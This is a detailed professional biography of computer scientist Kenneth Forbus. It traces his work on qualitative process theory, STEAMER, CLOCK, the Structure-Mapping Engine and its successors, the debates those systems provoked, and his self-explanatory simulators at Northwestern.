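# Kenneth Forbus: a professional biography, from the MIT AI Lab to Northwestern's Qualitative Reasoning Group

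## Training at MIT and qualitative process theory, 1973–1984

Kenneth D. Forbus is an American computer scientist who builds programs that reason about the physical world and draw analogies as people do. He is the Walter P. Murphy Professor of Computer Science and a professor of education at Northwestern University. His Northwestern faculty profile, *Ken Forbus*, lists three degrees, all from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ending with a doctorate in 1984.

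Forbus began working at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1973, started graduate study there in 1977, and published the first paper on his best-known idea, qualitative process theory, in 1981. After his doctorate, he taught at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where he helped write the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that draws analogies. By 1991 he had moved to Northwestern, where his Qualitative Reasoning Group later built CogSketch, which turns drawings into descriptions of shapes and spatial relations, and Companion, a single system meant to model many mental abilities working together.

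Most of this work belongs to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements built from named concepts and relations, and reasons by operating on those statements. For example, a program about a kitchen might include the statements that a kettle contains water and that it sits on a flame, along with a rule about how flames affect objects placed on them. Anyone can read the statements and trace a conclusion back to the ones that produced it.

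Qualitative reasoning applies this approach to continuous quantities such as heat or pressure, using distinctions like "rising" or "greater than" instead of exact numbers. Most people know, without a thermometer or an equation, that a sealed pot left on a hot stove may burst. Researchers in the 1980s called the subject qualitative physics. Forbus wrote in *Qualitative Physics*, a survey from his Illinois years, that its goal was to capture both what the ordinary person knows about the physical world and the unspoken knowledge that scientists and engineers rely on when they use their equations.

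### From vision to moving objects

In *Qualitative process theory*, an essay looking back on the theory, Forbus (1993) recalls that as an undergraduate he worked on vision with David Marr, a neuroscientist who was developing computational accounts of how brains see. Forbus wanted to study more central questions about thought, and Johan de Kleer, another young researcher at MIT, introduced him to a way of doing so. De Kleer had worked on SOPHIE, a program that taught people to find faults in electronic circuits. Watching it run persuaded Forbus that such programs could lead toward humanlike intelligence.

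In 1977 Forbus joined Gerald Sussman's group, which was trying to automate the reasoning of engineers. Forbus later credited the group with several ideas that spread through AI, including truth-maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each conclusion so that a program can withdraw it when a reason fails. He chose spatial reasoning as his own topic because his years of work on vision might help.

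The following year Forbus received draft papers by Pat Hayes, who wanted to write down, in logic, what ordinary people know about the physical world. Hayes had run into an old difficulty called the frame problem, which is how a reasoner can tell which facts change when something happens and which stay the same. The usual method described the whole world at one instant and then at the next, and it needed many rules to specify what each action left unchanged. Hayes proposed using "histories" instead. A history follows one object through time but covers only the space the object occupies, so two objects can affect each other only where their histories meet. Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, gives the example of someone building a clock in a basement, who can ignore the furnace in the corner unless it explodes.

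Forbus used histories in a program called FROB, which reasoned about balls moving through a space that the user had drawn. FROB used the diagram to divide the space into regions, then described motion with coarse states such as "flying left and down in this region" or "colliding with that surface". Simple rules gave the states that could follow each one. Applying the rules until no new states appeared produced a map of everything the ball might do, called an envisionment. One illustration in the 1984 paper has 86 states. If the user then assumed that a ball would never reach a certain place, FROB could remove the motions that led there, and it could rule out some collisions between balls.

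### STEAMER

The doctorate was to have extended FROB to complicated mechanisms such as clocks. But Forbus needed money, and took part-time work at BBN, a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where his later collaborator Dedre Gentner was a colleague. (The clocks had to wait until 1988, when work with Boi Faltings and Paul Nielsen produced a program that could understand them.)

At BBN, Al Stevens and Bruce Roberts were working on STEAMER, a program for training the operators of oil-fired steam plants on ships. Trainees already had a simulator, a warehouse-sized replica of a plant with gauges, pipes and noisy pumps. It was good for drilling procedures but very expensive. STEAMER would run the simulator's numerical model on a desktop machine and add explanations of why the plant behaved as it did. Forbus was responsible for producing humanlike explanations.

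The best available tool was the method in de Kleer's 1979 doctoral thesis, which modelled a system as connected devices and described each quantity by a sign showing whether a disturbance had raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged. In the summer of 1980 Forbus applied the method to a spring-loaded reducing valve, which uses feedback to hold steam pressure steady. His program sent a change through the network of device equations, recorded which change caused which, and turned the record into English sentences interleaved with color animations. The demonstration took two weeks to build and was a great success. Forbus then tried the method on the rest of the plant. By his account, the next two months brought mostly failures, and he spent the month after that working out what was going wrong.

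Part of the trouble was that a sign compares a quantity with only one reference value, whereas an engineer thinking about steam often needs several comparisons, and needs to know which of two rates is greater. With de Kleer's method, a program could work out that water in a kettle on a lit stove would get hotter, but not that it would boil or that turning down the flame would delay the boiling.

The method also got causes wrong. It assumed that causation followed the order in which the program computed changes, but an equation can be solved in any direction. In a simple model, heat is temperature multiplied by the amount of stuff. With the amount fixed, the method correctly implies that extra heat raises the temperature, but with the temperature fixed, it implies that extra heat changes the amount of water. The 1984 paper adds an example from a model of the kidney, in which a program could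 conclude from the definition of sodium concentration alone that more sodium causes more water. A healthy kidney does respond that way, but only through an elaborate feedback mechanism.

Finally, devices were the wrong units for explaining a steam plant. An electronics engineer can explain a circuit component by component, but textbooks on steam use heat flow and boiling, processes that cross the boundaries between components.

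STEAMER did well without the qualitative explanations because it gave trainees a graphical interface for exploring the simulation when such interfaces were new. The failures led to Forbus's thesis topic, but he also names as a primary motivation the difficulties he had trying to write a program from Hayes's axioms for liquids. Hayes had included what was happening to a liquid in the description of its state, which makes it hard to reason about two things happening at once, such as someone pouring water into a leaky tin can.

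### The theory

Qualitative process theory (QP theory) treats the process as the basic unit of explanation. After the first paper in 1981, Forbus submitted a long version to the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982, and it appeared in 1984. The long version was half of his doctoral thesis, *Qualitative Process Theory*, which MIT issued as a 179-page report in July 1984. The other half covered the algorithms and the results of running them.

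A process definition has five parts. For heat flow, Forbus fills them in roughly as follows:

| Part | What it contains | Heat flow |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | The objects involved | A source, a destination and a path between them |
| Preconditions | Facts that lie outside the theory, such as whether someone has opened a valve | The path can conduct heat |
| Quantity conditions | Comparisons between quantities, or facts about which other processes are active | The source is hotter than the destination |
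| Relations | What else holds while the process is active | There is a flow rate above zero, and it grows with the temperature difference |
| Influences | What the process changes directly | The flow rate drains heat from the source and adds it to the destination |

A process is active exactly when its preconditions and quantity conditions hold. The two are separate because physics can be used to predict a change in temperature but not whether somebody will turn a valve.

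Each quantity has an amount and a derivative, which is its rate of change. The program describes both without numbers, the derivative by its sign and the amount by its position in a quantity space, a set of values ranked against one another. The quantity space for the temperature of water on a stove might contain the freezing point, the boiling point and the temperature of the flame. Forbus calls such values limit points when processes start or stop at them. The ranking may be incomplete. If the program has no information on whether the flame is hotter than the boiling point, it leaves the two unordered and considers both cases.

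The choice of values follows what Forbus calls the relevance principle, which holds that a qualitative description should draw only distinctions that matter to the reasoning. Numerical ranges don't meet this standard. Widening an estimate of the water's temperature from 70–80 degrees Fahrenheit to 70–85 changes nothing of interest, but widening it to 70–220 means the water may be boiling.

Change enters through direct influences. The notation I+(Q, n) means that the number n adds to the rate of change of quantity Q, and I−(Q, n) that it subtracts from it. Direct influences combine by addition:

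dQ/dt = (sum of the positive influences) − (sum of the negative influences)

From there, changes spread through qualitative proportionalities. The statement Q₁ ∝Q+ Q₂ means that some function Q₁ = f(…, Q₂, …) determines Q₁ and strictly increases with Q₂; ∝Q− is the decreasing version. For example, the level of water in a cup is qualitatively proportional to the amount of water. That would be true if the level equaled the amount, its square, or the amount multiplied by the temperature. Changing part of a system and observing what else changes is enough to suggest such a weak statement. But because proportionalities are so weak, their effects can't be added. If Q₀ rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂, and both are rising, the theory can't determine how Q₀ changes. A modeler can strengthen a proportionality by specifying a point on the curve. For example, an elastic band exerts no force at its resting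 length, so it must exert some when stretched.

Unlike an equation, a qualitative proportionality has a direction. Newton's F = ma could become three different statements, and Forbus chooses the one in which acceleration rises with force and falls with mass, because the only way to accelerate an object is to apply a force to it. He doesn't allow a quantity to be influenced directly and indirectly at the same time, or proportionalities to form a loop. Feedback is still possible because direct influences act over time. For example, the amount of water in a tank affects the outflow and the outflow affects the amount, but the second link is a direct influence, so the proportionalities don't form a loop.

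The theory depends on the sole mechanism assumption, which holds that processes cause every change in a physical system, directly or indirectly. (The 1993 essay makes an exception for the actions of agents.) This assumption repairs the causal arguments that had gone wrong at BBN. Heat flow can change heat, and fluid flow can change the amount of water, but in most people's physics no process acts directly on temperature, which depends on the other two. The theory therefore allows "more heat raises the temperature" but not the odd conclusion about the amount of water. The assumption also allows reasoning by exclusion, because a program with a complete list of processes can work out every way in which a situation could change. If the list is incomplete, the program will miss the effects of the missing processes, but Forbus doubted that anyone could use or correct physical knowledge without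 some assumption of this kind.

Qualitative process theory specifies the form of a physical model but leaves its content open. Forbus used it to represent Newtonian, Aristotelian and "impetus" accounts of motion. In the Aristotelian account, an object moves only while something pushes it. Psychologists had found the impetus account in many students. This flexibility was useful for tutoring programs, which need to represent wrong ideas as well as right ones.

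### Filling and draining at once

One of the examples in Forbus's 1984 paper has three tanks in a row, joined by pipes. The pressure is highest in tank A and lowest in tank C, so tank B fills from A and drains into C at the same time. A program using the theory would first list the possible flows, one in each direction through each pipe, and then check the pressures to determine which are active. In this case, the active flows are from A to B and from B to C.

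Next it works out the changes. Tank A has only an outflow, so its amount of water falls, which lowers the level and the pressure. Tank C has only an inflow, so all three rise. Tank B has one positive influence and one negative, so whether its level rises or falls can't be determined from the signs alone. Knowing that the inflow is greater than the outflow would be enough to conclude that the level rises. The method Forbus tried on STEAMER had no way to express this comparison of rates.

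The program then determines what could happen next by finding quantities that are moving toward a limit point. The pressures in A and B may become equal, which stops the first flow; those in B and C may become equal, which stops the second; or both may happen together. Finding which takes the least time would require calculus, but QP theory has no numbers to integrate, so the program keeps all three possibilities.

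If A and B level out first, water still runs from B to C, so the pressure in B drops below that in A and the flow from A to B starts again. This appears as a loop on the program's map of states, as if the flow were switching on and off, but in real water the levels sink toward balance, one following the other. Forbus calls the false loop "stutter" and gives a rule for detecting it. Two equal quantities that are moving apart become unequal in an instant, and if something pushed them apart for only an instant, they also return to equality in an instant. A loop made of such momentary episodes is stutter. A block bouncing on a spring is not, because it spends a stretch of time in motion on each swing.

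Keeping every possibility can be useful. For a sealed boiler over a flame, the analysis finds two ways an explosion could occur, one while the water is still boiling and another after it has all turned to steam. It can't determine whether either will happen. Forbus had to add a fact from outside the theory, that steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, even to show that the pressure rises during boiling.

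In 1984, the basic deductions of qualitative process theory ran on a computer, as did a program for predicting possible behaviors and another for interpreting measurements. Forbus cautioned that the paper's worked examples were not the output of a running program. He had not tested the theory on people either, and he said that his remark that beginners often mistake stutter for real oscillation was based on informal observation.

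### The "Prolegomena" dispute

The most sustained attack on the field came eight years later. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Qualitative Physics*, Sacks and Doyle (1992) concluded that it had made little progress in automating the reasoning of experts. Elisha Sacks, at Princeton, had published on the subject, and Jon Doyle, at MIT, had done early work on truth maintenance in Sussman's group. They treated QP theory, de Kleer's approach and Benjamin Kuipers's QSIM as versions of one method, which they labeled SPQR, for "simulation of processes by qualitative reasoning".

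Sacks and Doyle drew their main evidence from a standard collection of 55 papers, in which they found 37 examples with equations. By merging redundant functions, they reduced 30 of these to three simple forms. Sixteen described only a quantity that grows more slowly or shrinks faster the more of it there is, as with water settling in a U-shaped tube. Eleven described a block on a spring or an equivalent, and three were coupled pairs of the first kind. Five of the other seven involved no change over time. The method could not fully analyze even the spring, because its map of states left open whether the swings died away, stayed constant or grew. Sacks and Doyle argued that experts ask where a system ends up in the long run, and find out by writing specific equations and applying advanced mathematics and numerical computation. They urged the field to automate that process.

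Forbus wrote a reply, *The Physics of Futures Past*, for the same issue of the journal *Computational Intelligence*. In the manuscript, dated September 1991, he rejected nearly everything in the paper he was answering, often scathingly. He argued that prediction had never been the field's only goal, and that calling his two-tank example a "U-tube" skipped the hard part. His program received a list of containers, pipes and substances, with no equations, and had to determine whether heat mattered, whether a pipe might be blocked and whether to consider gases. He also objected that the count left out examples published without equations, including a model of a steam plant that he had built with his student Brian Falkenhainer.

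He also defended ambiguity. He argued that a grammar of English isn't a failure because it doesn't predict the next word of a sentence, and that a description of possible behaviors can likewise show a designer which dangers to rule out before any numbers are chosen. He also noted that auto mechanics and power plant operators reason well about complex systems, often without knowing what a differential equation is. His best practical example was a controller for ovens that cure composite parts. It raised the heat when it recognized that a part had stopped giving off gas, which gave faster curing and higher yields than statistical methods. The controller used numbers as well as qualitative distinctions, so it supports combining the two but does little to show that qualitative reasoning is enough on its own.

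In a separate reply, *Narrow views, old talks, new beginnings* (1992), Williams, Shirley, de Kleer and others sought to clarify the field's goals and describe its main lines of research. Sacks and Doyle answered their critics in an afterword and conceded much. They regretted that their paper was "not the one we wish we had written", explained that by experts they had meant scientists and engineers, and agreed that building the model was a central problem, perhaps the central one. They still held that mathematics offered the quickest route to an artificial engineer and that the field's descriptions were too coarse.

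Sacks and Doyle had a point about coarseness. The equations dx/dt = x and dx/dt = x³ receive the same qualitative description, although a quantity obeying the first grows exponentially and one obeying the second reaches infinity in a finite time. Their spring example is less damaging than they made it out to be. In 1984 Forbus had added a small theory of energy to the basic machinery to show that a spring with friction comes to rest, and Sacks and Doyle reached the same conclusion in the same way. Their count therefore measures how little the basic machinery can do once somebody has set up the equations, and it measures almost nothing about setting them up, which took most of Forbus's effort.

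### "Demo or die"

Progress toward applications was slow, and Forbus defended this in his 1993 essay. American funders were then pressing researchers toward applied work under the slogan "demo or die". Forbus responded by describing how long his own theory had taken. The valve demonstration took two weeks. Once he understood the failures, the first paper on QP theory took about six more months, and the journal version did not appear until 1984. It was 1993 before his group thought it had the ideas and technology to try useful applications again, including self-explanatory simulators, its belated answer to STEAMER. He believed none of this would have been possible if he had been obliged to produce a new demonstration every year.

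Industry did adopt some of the field's ideas. A later survey, *Qualitative Reasoning*, reports that qualitative representations were used in commercial software for curing composites, and that the first product known to have been designed with these techniques went on sale in 1994. Forbus's argument still rests on his own account of a single case from his career. That case also grew out of an applied project, because work on the steam plant exposed what was wrong with the qualitative physics of 1979. Forbus allowed for this, arguing that basic researchers should stay close to real problems as long as nobody requires them to solve those problems on a short timetable.

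## The Illinois years and the analogy program built with Dedre Gentner

After finishing his doctorate in 1984, Forbus joined the computer science department at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He became the founding head of the AI group at the university's Beckman Institute, and in 1987 he won a young investigator award from the National Science Foundation. He stayed until 1990, when he joined Northwestern, according to the McCormick School of Engineering's *Ken Forbus Receives Humboldt Research Award From German Foundation*.

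The Qualitative Reasoning Group began at Illinois. Paul Nielsen wrote his doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Approach to Rigid Body Mechanics* (1988), under Forbus, and in the acknowledgments he thanks eight other members of the group by name, including Brian Falkenhainer and Boi Faltings. Nielsen and Faltings worked with Forbus on machines. Falkenhainer worked on analogy with Forbus and Dedre Gentner, who had moved from BBN to the Illinois psychology department.

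### CLOCK

CLOCK, a program by Forbus, Nielsen and Faltings, carried out the plan Forbus had put aside for STEAMER. Faltings had worked out how to describe the positions a machine's parts can take, and Nielsen added the forces and motions that pass between them. Forbus, Nielsen and Faltings (1991), in *Qualitative spatial reasoning*, report that CLOCK produced the first complete qualitative simulation of a mechanical clock from first principles. That is, it started from the shapes of the parts, with no built-in rules about what gears do.

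Qualitative process theory allows a lot of reasoning with very few numbers, but the three researchers doubted that this was possible for shapes. Their "poverty conjecture" is that no purely qualitative description of space will serve every purpose. They give the example of two wheels, one with a bump on its rim and the other with a notch. Whether the wheels roll smoothly against each other depends on the exact shape of the notch and on the wheels' diameters, because the bump may fit the notch on the first turn and miss it on the next. CLOCK therefore began with exact drawings and worked out a qualitative description for the particular machine.

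The main test was a real clock with eleven gears, a spring, a ratchet and an escapement, in which a pair of rocking pallets lets a toothed wheel advance one tooth per swing of the pendulum. The researchers digitized photographs of the parts and treated them all as lying in one plane. For each pair of parts that could touch, CLOCK computed a configuration space, a map in which each point represents one arrangement of the two parts. Some regions of the map are impossible because the parts would overlap, and the parts touch along the edges of those regions. Dividing the map along such edges reduces the infinitely many possible positions to a finite list of places.

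Combining the lists for all the pairs could have produced up to 1.6 billion arrangements. CLOCK reduced these to 58 by merging places that led to the same motions and ignoring tiny irregularities and the slight play between meshed gears. Adding the directions in which the parts could move gave 462 states.

Nielsen examined every state and transition and found them all physically reasonable. The researchers also traced each step of a horologist's explanation of an escapement through the map. In that explanation, one tooth slides off a pallet, another drops onto the opposite pallet, and the wheel recoils a little and then pushes the pendulum back. The map also contained the behavior of a clock that is running down, in which the pallets strike several times between the same two teeth before the wheel advances.

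But a sequence of steps can be impossible even when each step is possible, and nothing in CLOCK's map ruled out a recoil that drove the clock backward indefinitely. The program also could not reason about energy or handle linkages, whose parts don't turn or slide on fixed axes. The spacing of the escapement had to be accurate to 0.1 percent, so the researchers corrected the photographed shapes by trial and error. For nearly every pair of parts, the configuration space took a night to compute, while the qualitative steps that followed took minutes. CLOCK did derive a recognizable explanation of a clock from its parts, but most of the work was in the numerical geometry, as one would expect from the poverty conjecture.

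### Structure-mapping theory

Falkenhainer was writing PHINEAS, a learning program that used analogies to discover and improve qualitative models of processes such as heat flow. The program needed a way to match one situation with another. Gentner had published structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of how people do this, in 1983.

According to the theory, people understand an analogy by aligning the relations in two situations, the better-known base and the target it helps explain. The objects need not look alike. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give the example of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who objected when the US Supreme Court struck down part of the Voting Rights Act in 2013. She compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet. A statute looks nothing like an umbrella, but in both cases someone takes the success of a protection as proof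 that it is unnecessary.

A much simpler pair of statements is enough to show the rules. Suppose that Fido chased Fluffy, and that Fluffy chased Squeaky. The theory sets three conditions:

- **Matched relations must have matched arguments.** If the first chase corresponds to the second, then the chasers correspond, and so do the chased. Fido goes with Fluffy, and Fluffy goes with Squeaky.
- **Matching is one-to-one.** Fluffy in the first statement can't also go with Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same animal.
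- **Connected systems of relations beat isolated ones.** Gentner calls this preference systematicity. It favors matches held together by higher-order relations such as "causes", which link whole statements to each other.

If we then learn that Fluffy hid because Fido was chasing, the analogy suggests that Squeaky hid too. This is a candidate inference, and it may be false.

Relations normally have to be identical to match, though the theory also allows a match between two relations that share a close broader meaning, such as "raced after" and "chased". The rule for quantities is looser, so pressure can correspond to temperature if the two occupy the same position in a larger matching structure.

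Experiments had given some support to systematicity before the program existed. Adults interpreting analogies tended to include relations and leave out object properties, and they judged an analogy sounder when the two sides shared a connected system. Eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, managed difficult mappings better when the base was systematic.

### SME on water and heat

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1986) introduced the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) in a conference paper. Their standard example comes from the full description that followed, Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*. It uses water flow to explain heat flow, and the program receives these statements:

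| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| Water flows from a beaker to a vial through a pipe | Heat flows from coffee to an ice cube through a metal bar |
| The pressure in the beaker is greater than in the vial | The temperature of the coffee is greater than that of the ice cube |
| The diameter of the beaker is greater than that of the vial | |
| The difference in pressure causes the flow | |
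| The water is a liquid and has a flat top | The coffee is a liquid and has a flat top |

In its first stage, SME pairs every statement in the base with every statement in the target that uses the same relation or property, and then pairs their arguments. It ignores contradictions at this point. "Greater than" occurs twice in the base and once in the target, so SME pairs temperature with both pressure and diameter. It pairs water with heat because both flow, and with coffee because both are liquids.

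The second stage groups these local matches into clusters, called kernels, that satisfy the rules on arguments and one-to-one matching. The pressure difference and the flow go into one kernel because a single causal statement in the base covers them both. The diameters form a separate kernel, as do the properties of the two liquids. SME then scores each kernel by how many statements it contains and how deeply they are nested. Each match passes part of its score (80 percent in the 1989 version) down to the matches between its arguments, so deeper structures score higher.

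The third stage merges kernels into a complete interpretation, starting with the highest-scoring one, which here is pressure and flow. It can't add diameter because temperature is already matched with pressure, or the liquids because water is already matched with heat. In the 1989 run, the pressure interpretation scored highest, ahead of 3.94 for the diameters and 2.44 for the liquids.

This leaves one statement in the base, that the difference in pressure causes the flow, which is connected to the winning match but has no counterpart in the target. SME copies it to the target and substitutes the corresponding items, which produces the candidate inference that the difference in temperature causes the flow of heat.

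The inference happens to be right, but SME cannot check it. SME also has no built-in rule favoring pressure. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that if the lesson were about how much heat different objects can hold, diameter would belong in the analogy, because a container's width affects how much water it holds. When an object in the base has no match in the target, SME adds a placeholder to the target that means "something like" the original object. Scientists once did something similar when they reasoned from water to heat and proposed caloric, a fluid that turned out not to exist.

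### The cost of matching

Finding the best match between two networks of statements is a graph matching problem, and the computation it requires in general grows exponentially with the size of the networks. The worst case for SME is a pair of descriptions that have no connecting structure and repeat the same property throughout. Ten such statements on each side can be paired in 3,628,800 ways.

The original program built every consistent interpretation. It usually finished in seconds because connected descriptions rule out most combinations early, but the last merging step sometimes hit its worst-case running time. In 1990 Forbus and a colleague replaced exhaustive merging with a "greedy" method, which *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) explains in detail. The program takes the best kernel, adds the next best that is consistent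 with it, and continues without reconsidering any choice. By default it produces at most three interpretations and drops any that scores more than 20 percent below the best.

For descriptions with n items, the running time now grows no faster than n² log n, so doubling the size of a problem a little more than quadruples the time. In more than 5,800 comparisons from the group's simulations, the actual running time was far below this limit. With the faster method, SME may miss the best interpretation, but Forbus and Gentner consider this acceptable in a model of human thought, which also has to be quick.

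Other researchers reduced the computation in other ways. John Hummel and Keith Holyoak's LISA and Mark Keane's IAM select a structure in one situation and then project it onto the other. SME aligns the two situations before projecting anything, so nobody has to decide in advance which part of the base matters. Gentner and Forbus argue that this fits how people unexpectedly find patterns they had not noticed in either situation alone. Holyoak also held that a person's goals guide the matching itself, whereas SME matches by structure, and separate programs evaluate whether the result is useful.

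### Timing experiments

The two approaches make different predictions about the first moments of understanding. "Some salesmen are bulldozers" makes sense, but "Some bulldozers are salesmen" doesn't. If people begin by extracting a pattern from "bulldozers" and applying it to "salesmen", the reversed sentence should seem wrong from the start. If they begin by aligning the two ideas, the order shouldn't matter until they start drawing inferences.

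Phillip Wolff and Gentner tested this in a 2011 study. They briefly showed people forward and reversed metaphors, along with literally true statements and scrambled nonsense, and asked whether each was comprehensible. When people had to answer within 500 milliseconds, they rated forward and reversed metaphors as equally comprehensible. With a deadline of 1,600 milliseconds, they strongly preferred the forward versions. Forbus and colleagues describe the same pattern with deadlines of 600 and 1,200 milliseconds.

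Even at the 500-millisecond deadline, people accepted the literal statements and rejected the nonsense, so they were processing meaning, and the failure to find a difference was not simply due to guessing. The result is good evidence against projection as the first step, but weaker evidence for SME in particular, because other models, such as Robert Goldstone's SIAM, also start with alignment.

In 2012 Eyal Sagi, Gentner and Andrew Lovett tested a more distinctive prediction of SME. Psychologists had long known that people are quick to answer "different" when two things are very unlike each other. SME accounts for this because its first stage finds few matches and the comparison can stop there. But naming a particular difference requires a finished alignment, which SME reaches sooner when the two things are similar. People should therefore be faster to name a difference between similar things,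 and the study found that they were. In 2017 Forbus and his coauthors knew of no other simulation that predicted both patterns.

### MAC/FAC and SAGE

SME needs two situations to compare, but people often start with only one, which reminds them of another. Forbus, Gentner and Keith Law modeled this process of reminding in MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), published in 1995.

Its first step is a crude search of everything in memory. For each stored situation, the program keeps a list of how often each relation and property occurs, ignoring how they connect. It multiplies the matching entries in the lists for the current situation and a stored one, then adds up the results. The total estimates how many local matches SME would find, using a fraction of the computation. In the second step, SME properly compares up to three of the best candidates with the current situation.

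Surface resemblances often bring the wrong memory to mind, yet people can readily see that it is a poor analogy once they have thought of it. MAC/FAC's division into two steps accounts for this, because the first step retrieves the poor match and the second exposes it. The program matched human data on which kinds of reminders were easier or harder to retrieve, but not on the exact rates.

SAGE, the sequential analogical generalization engine, uses SME to form general concepts from examples. It stores the first example and compares the next one with it. If their similarity score passes a threshold, SAGE stores what the two have in common as a generalization and tracks how often each part appears in later examples. Otherwise it stores the new example separately. Given a sparrow, a thrush, a starling and a finch, all labeled "bird", SAGE would form something like the concept of a songbird.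 It would store a stork separately because it is too different, but after a heron and an egret arrived, SAGE could form a second concept of tall, long-legged birds.

An earlier version called SEQL simulated an experiment on infants. Gary Marcus and colleagues had played seven-month-olds strings of syllables with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The infants then paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new syllables in the old one. Sven Kuehne, Gentner and Forbus reported in 2000 that SEQL reproduced this generalization by aligning the strings. The simulation shows that comparison is enough to learn such a pattern if the learner already represents which syllables are the same, but it can't show that infants learn it this way.

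### The dispute over hand-coded inputs

Whoever wrote the table of statements about water and heat gave the program a good deal of help by describing heat as a thing that flows from a source to a destination along a path, and using the same relation for water. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter centered their criticism on this help in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that the hard part of analogy is finding the right description of a situation, that people revise their descriptions as they compare, and that a program given two neatly matching descriptions has little left to discover. They preferred Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves puzzles about strings of letters and builds its descriptions while it looks for a match.

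Forbus, Gentner, Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson replied in *Analogy Just Looks Like High-Level Perception* (1998). They agreed that description and comparison affect each other, but argued that separate programs can pass results back and forth, so matching need not be fused with perception. PHINEAS, for example, gave descriptions produced by other programs to SME. They also made the same charge against Copycat, arguing that its designers had built its concepts by hand for one tiny world of letters and that it could not draw analogies about anything else.

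The 1989 paper had already addressed a related danger. SME lets users change its matching rules, and the authors warned that adjusting them for every example would produce only a collection of "wind-up toys", so they ran all their psychological simulations with fixed sets of rules. But fixed rules do not stop a researcher from choosing convenient descriptions. Forbus and colleagues later conceded much of this point. They call the problem tailorability and say that modelers may bias their descriptions without knowing it. They note that several rival models, including LISA, had been tested only on examples written by hand.

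Their remedy is to take descriptions from other systems. According to Gentner and Forbus, people wrote most of SME's inputs in the early research, but for the past two decades most have come from systems that process language, images or chains of reasoning. Some of those systems recognize what is in a picture using deep learning, in which a network learns from large numbers of examples.

This answers the charge that SME succeeds only when it is given the solution. A milder version of the objection remains, because people still decide which relations the other systems can express, and Forbus and his coauthors accept that nobody yet knows which relations the human mind uses. They limit their own choices by requiring the same descriptions to work for several tasks, but this tests whether the descriptions are adequate rather than whether human minds use them.

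### Four decades of joint work

Gentner also became a professor at Northwestern, and she and Forbus, who are married, have worked on SME ever since. Her theory supplied the program's design, and the order of the program's steps suggested the experiments on timing. Psychological considerations also changed the program. The 1989 version had separate rules for analogies and for ordinary similarity, which implied that people know what kind of comparison they are making before they make it. Forbus and Gentner dropped the separation, and SME now looks for matches of every kind and classifies the comparison by what it finds.

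Gentner was announced as the winner of the David E. Rumelhart Prize, a $100,000 award for contributions to the theory of human cognition, at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting in July 2015. Northwestern University's announcement, *Dedre Gentner Awarded Rumelhart Prize in Cognitive Science*, credits SME and her collaboration with Forbus and Falkenhainer with turning structure-mapping theory into a precise and practical procedure. By then SME was also part of two much larger systems from Forbus's group, CogSketch and Companion.

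## The Qualitative Reasoning Group at Northwestern

Gentner moved to Northwestern in 1990, the same year as Forbus, according to Gentner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020). *Self-Explanatory Simulations* (1990), a conference paper Forbus wrote with Falkenhainer, still lists his address as the University of Illinois, where the National Science Foundation funded his work on qualitative physics until August 14 of that year. Forbus joined the Institute for the Learning Sciences, which Northwestern had founded a year earlier with support from Andersen Consulting. The group spent much of its first decade there working on teaching software.

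The Qualitative Reasoning Group says it studies qualitative reasoning, sketches, analogy, learning by reading, and the use of all these in education and entertainment. It both builds new systems and models human thought. Most of its money has come from the American military. The group's *Previous Projects* lists 20 past projects, 14 of which had funding from the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research or the defense research agency DARPA. The National Science Foundation funded five, and NASA funded a virtual solar system. The military agencies also funded nonmilitary work, including a DARPA project on teaching science and engineering.

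Several of Forbus's students built the systems described below. Academic Tree's *Kenneth D. Forbus* lists Andrew Lovett, who finished in 2012 and modeled how people solve visual puzzles, and Jon Wetzel, who finished in 2014 and worked on CogSketch. Maria Chang's 2016 dissertation was about learning from text and sketches together.

### Simulators that explain themselves

STEAMER had used a numerical model that somebody else had written. In *Towards Tutor Compilers*, Forbus (1991) recalled how hard it had been just to find out which parts of the steam plant the code covered. He and Falkenhainer, by then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, decided to generate the numerical model and its explanations together.

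Their program, SIMGEN, takes three inputs: a description of some area of physics in QP theory, a library of equations, and a description of the particular system to simulate. The library fills in what the qualitative description leaves out. For example, QP theory may state only that the level of a liquid rises with its amount. For a cylindrical can, the library adds the formula:

level = amount / (density × π × radius²)

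SIMGEN first works out every qualitative state the system could be in. For each state, it collects the equations that apply, then writes code to advance them through time and detect when the system enters another state. The qualitative proportionalities determine the order of calculation. For example, the amount of water determines the level, and the level determines the pressure, so the simulator updates them in that order. Its causal explanations therefore follow the steps it used to compute the numbers.

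The simulator can easily miss some changes, such as when two quantities are equal for only an instant between ticks of the simulated clock. When it detects that one has overtaken the other, it goes back and searches for the moment they were equal.

In Forbus's example, a can of water sits on a stove, and the user types questions in a formal language. When the user asked what was happening at 100 seconds, the simulator reported that heat was flowing from the stove to the water. It returned no temperature for the steam because there was no steam yet, although the numerical model contained a meaningless value for it. It predicted that boiling would start at 238.6 seconds. It could also describe the one alternative, in which the water reaches the stove's temperature before it boils and nothing further happens.

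The number of qualitative states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the system, so in 1991 SIMGEN was suitable only for small examples. Forbus thought that a simulator on the scale of STEAMER would need a breakthrough. A second paper called *Self-Explanatory Simulations* (Forbus and Falkenhainer, 1992) describes their next step, to medium-sized systems. The simulators also could not explain what a part was for. Forbus's demonstrations showed that a program can combine the two kinds of model, but he had not tested whether students learned more from the simulators.

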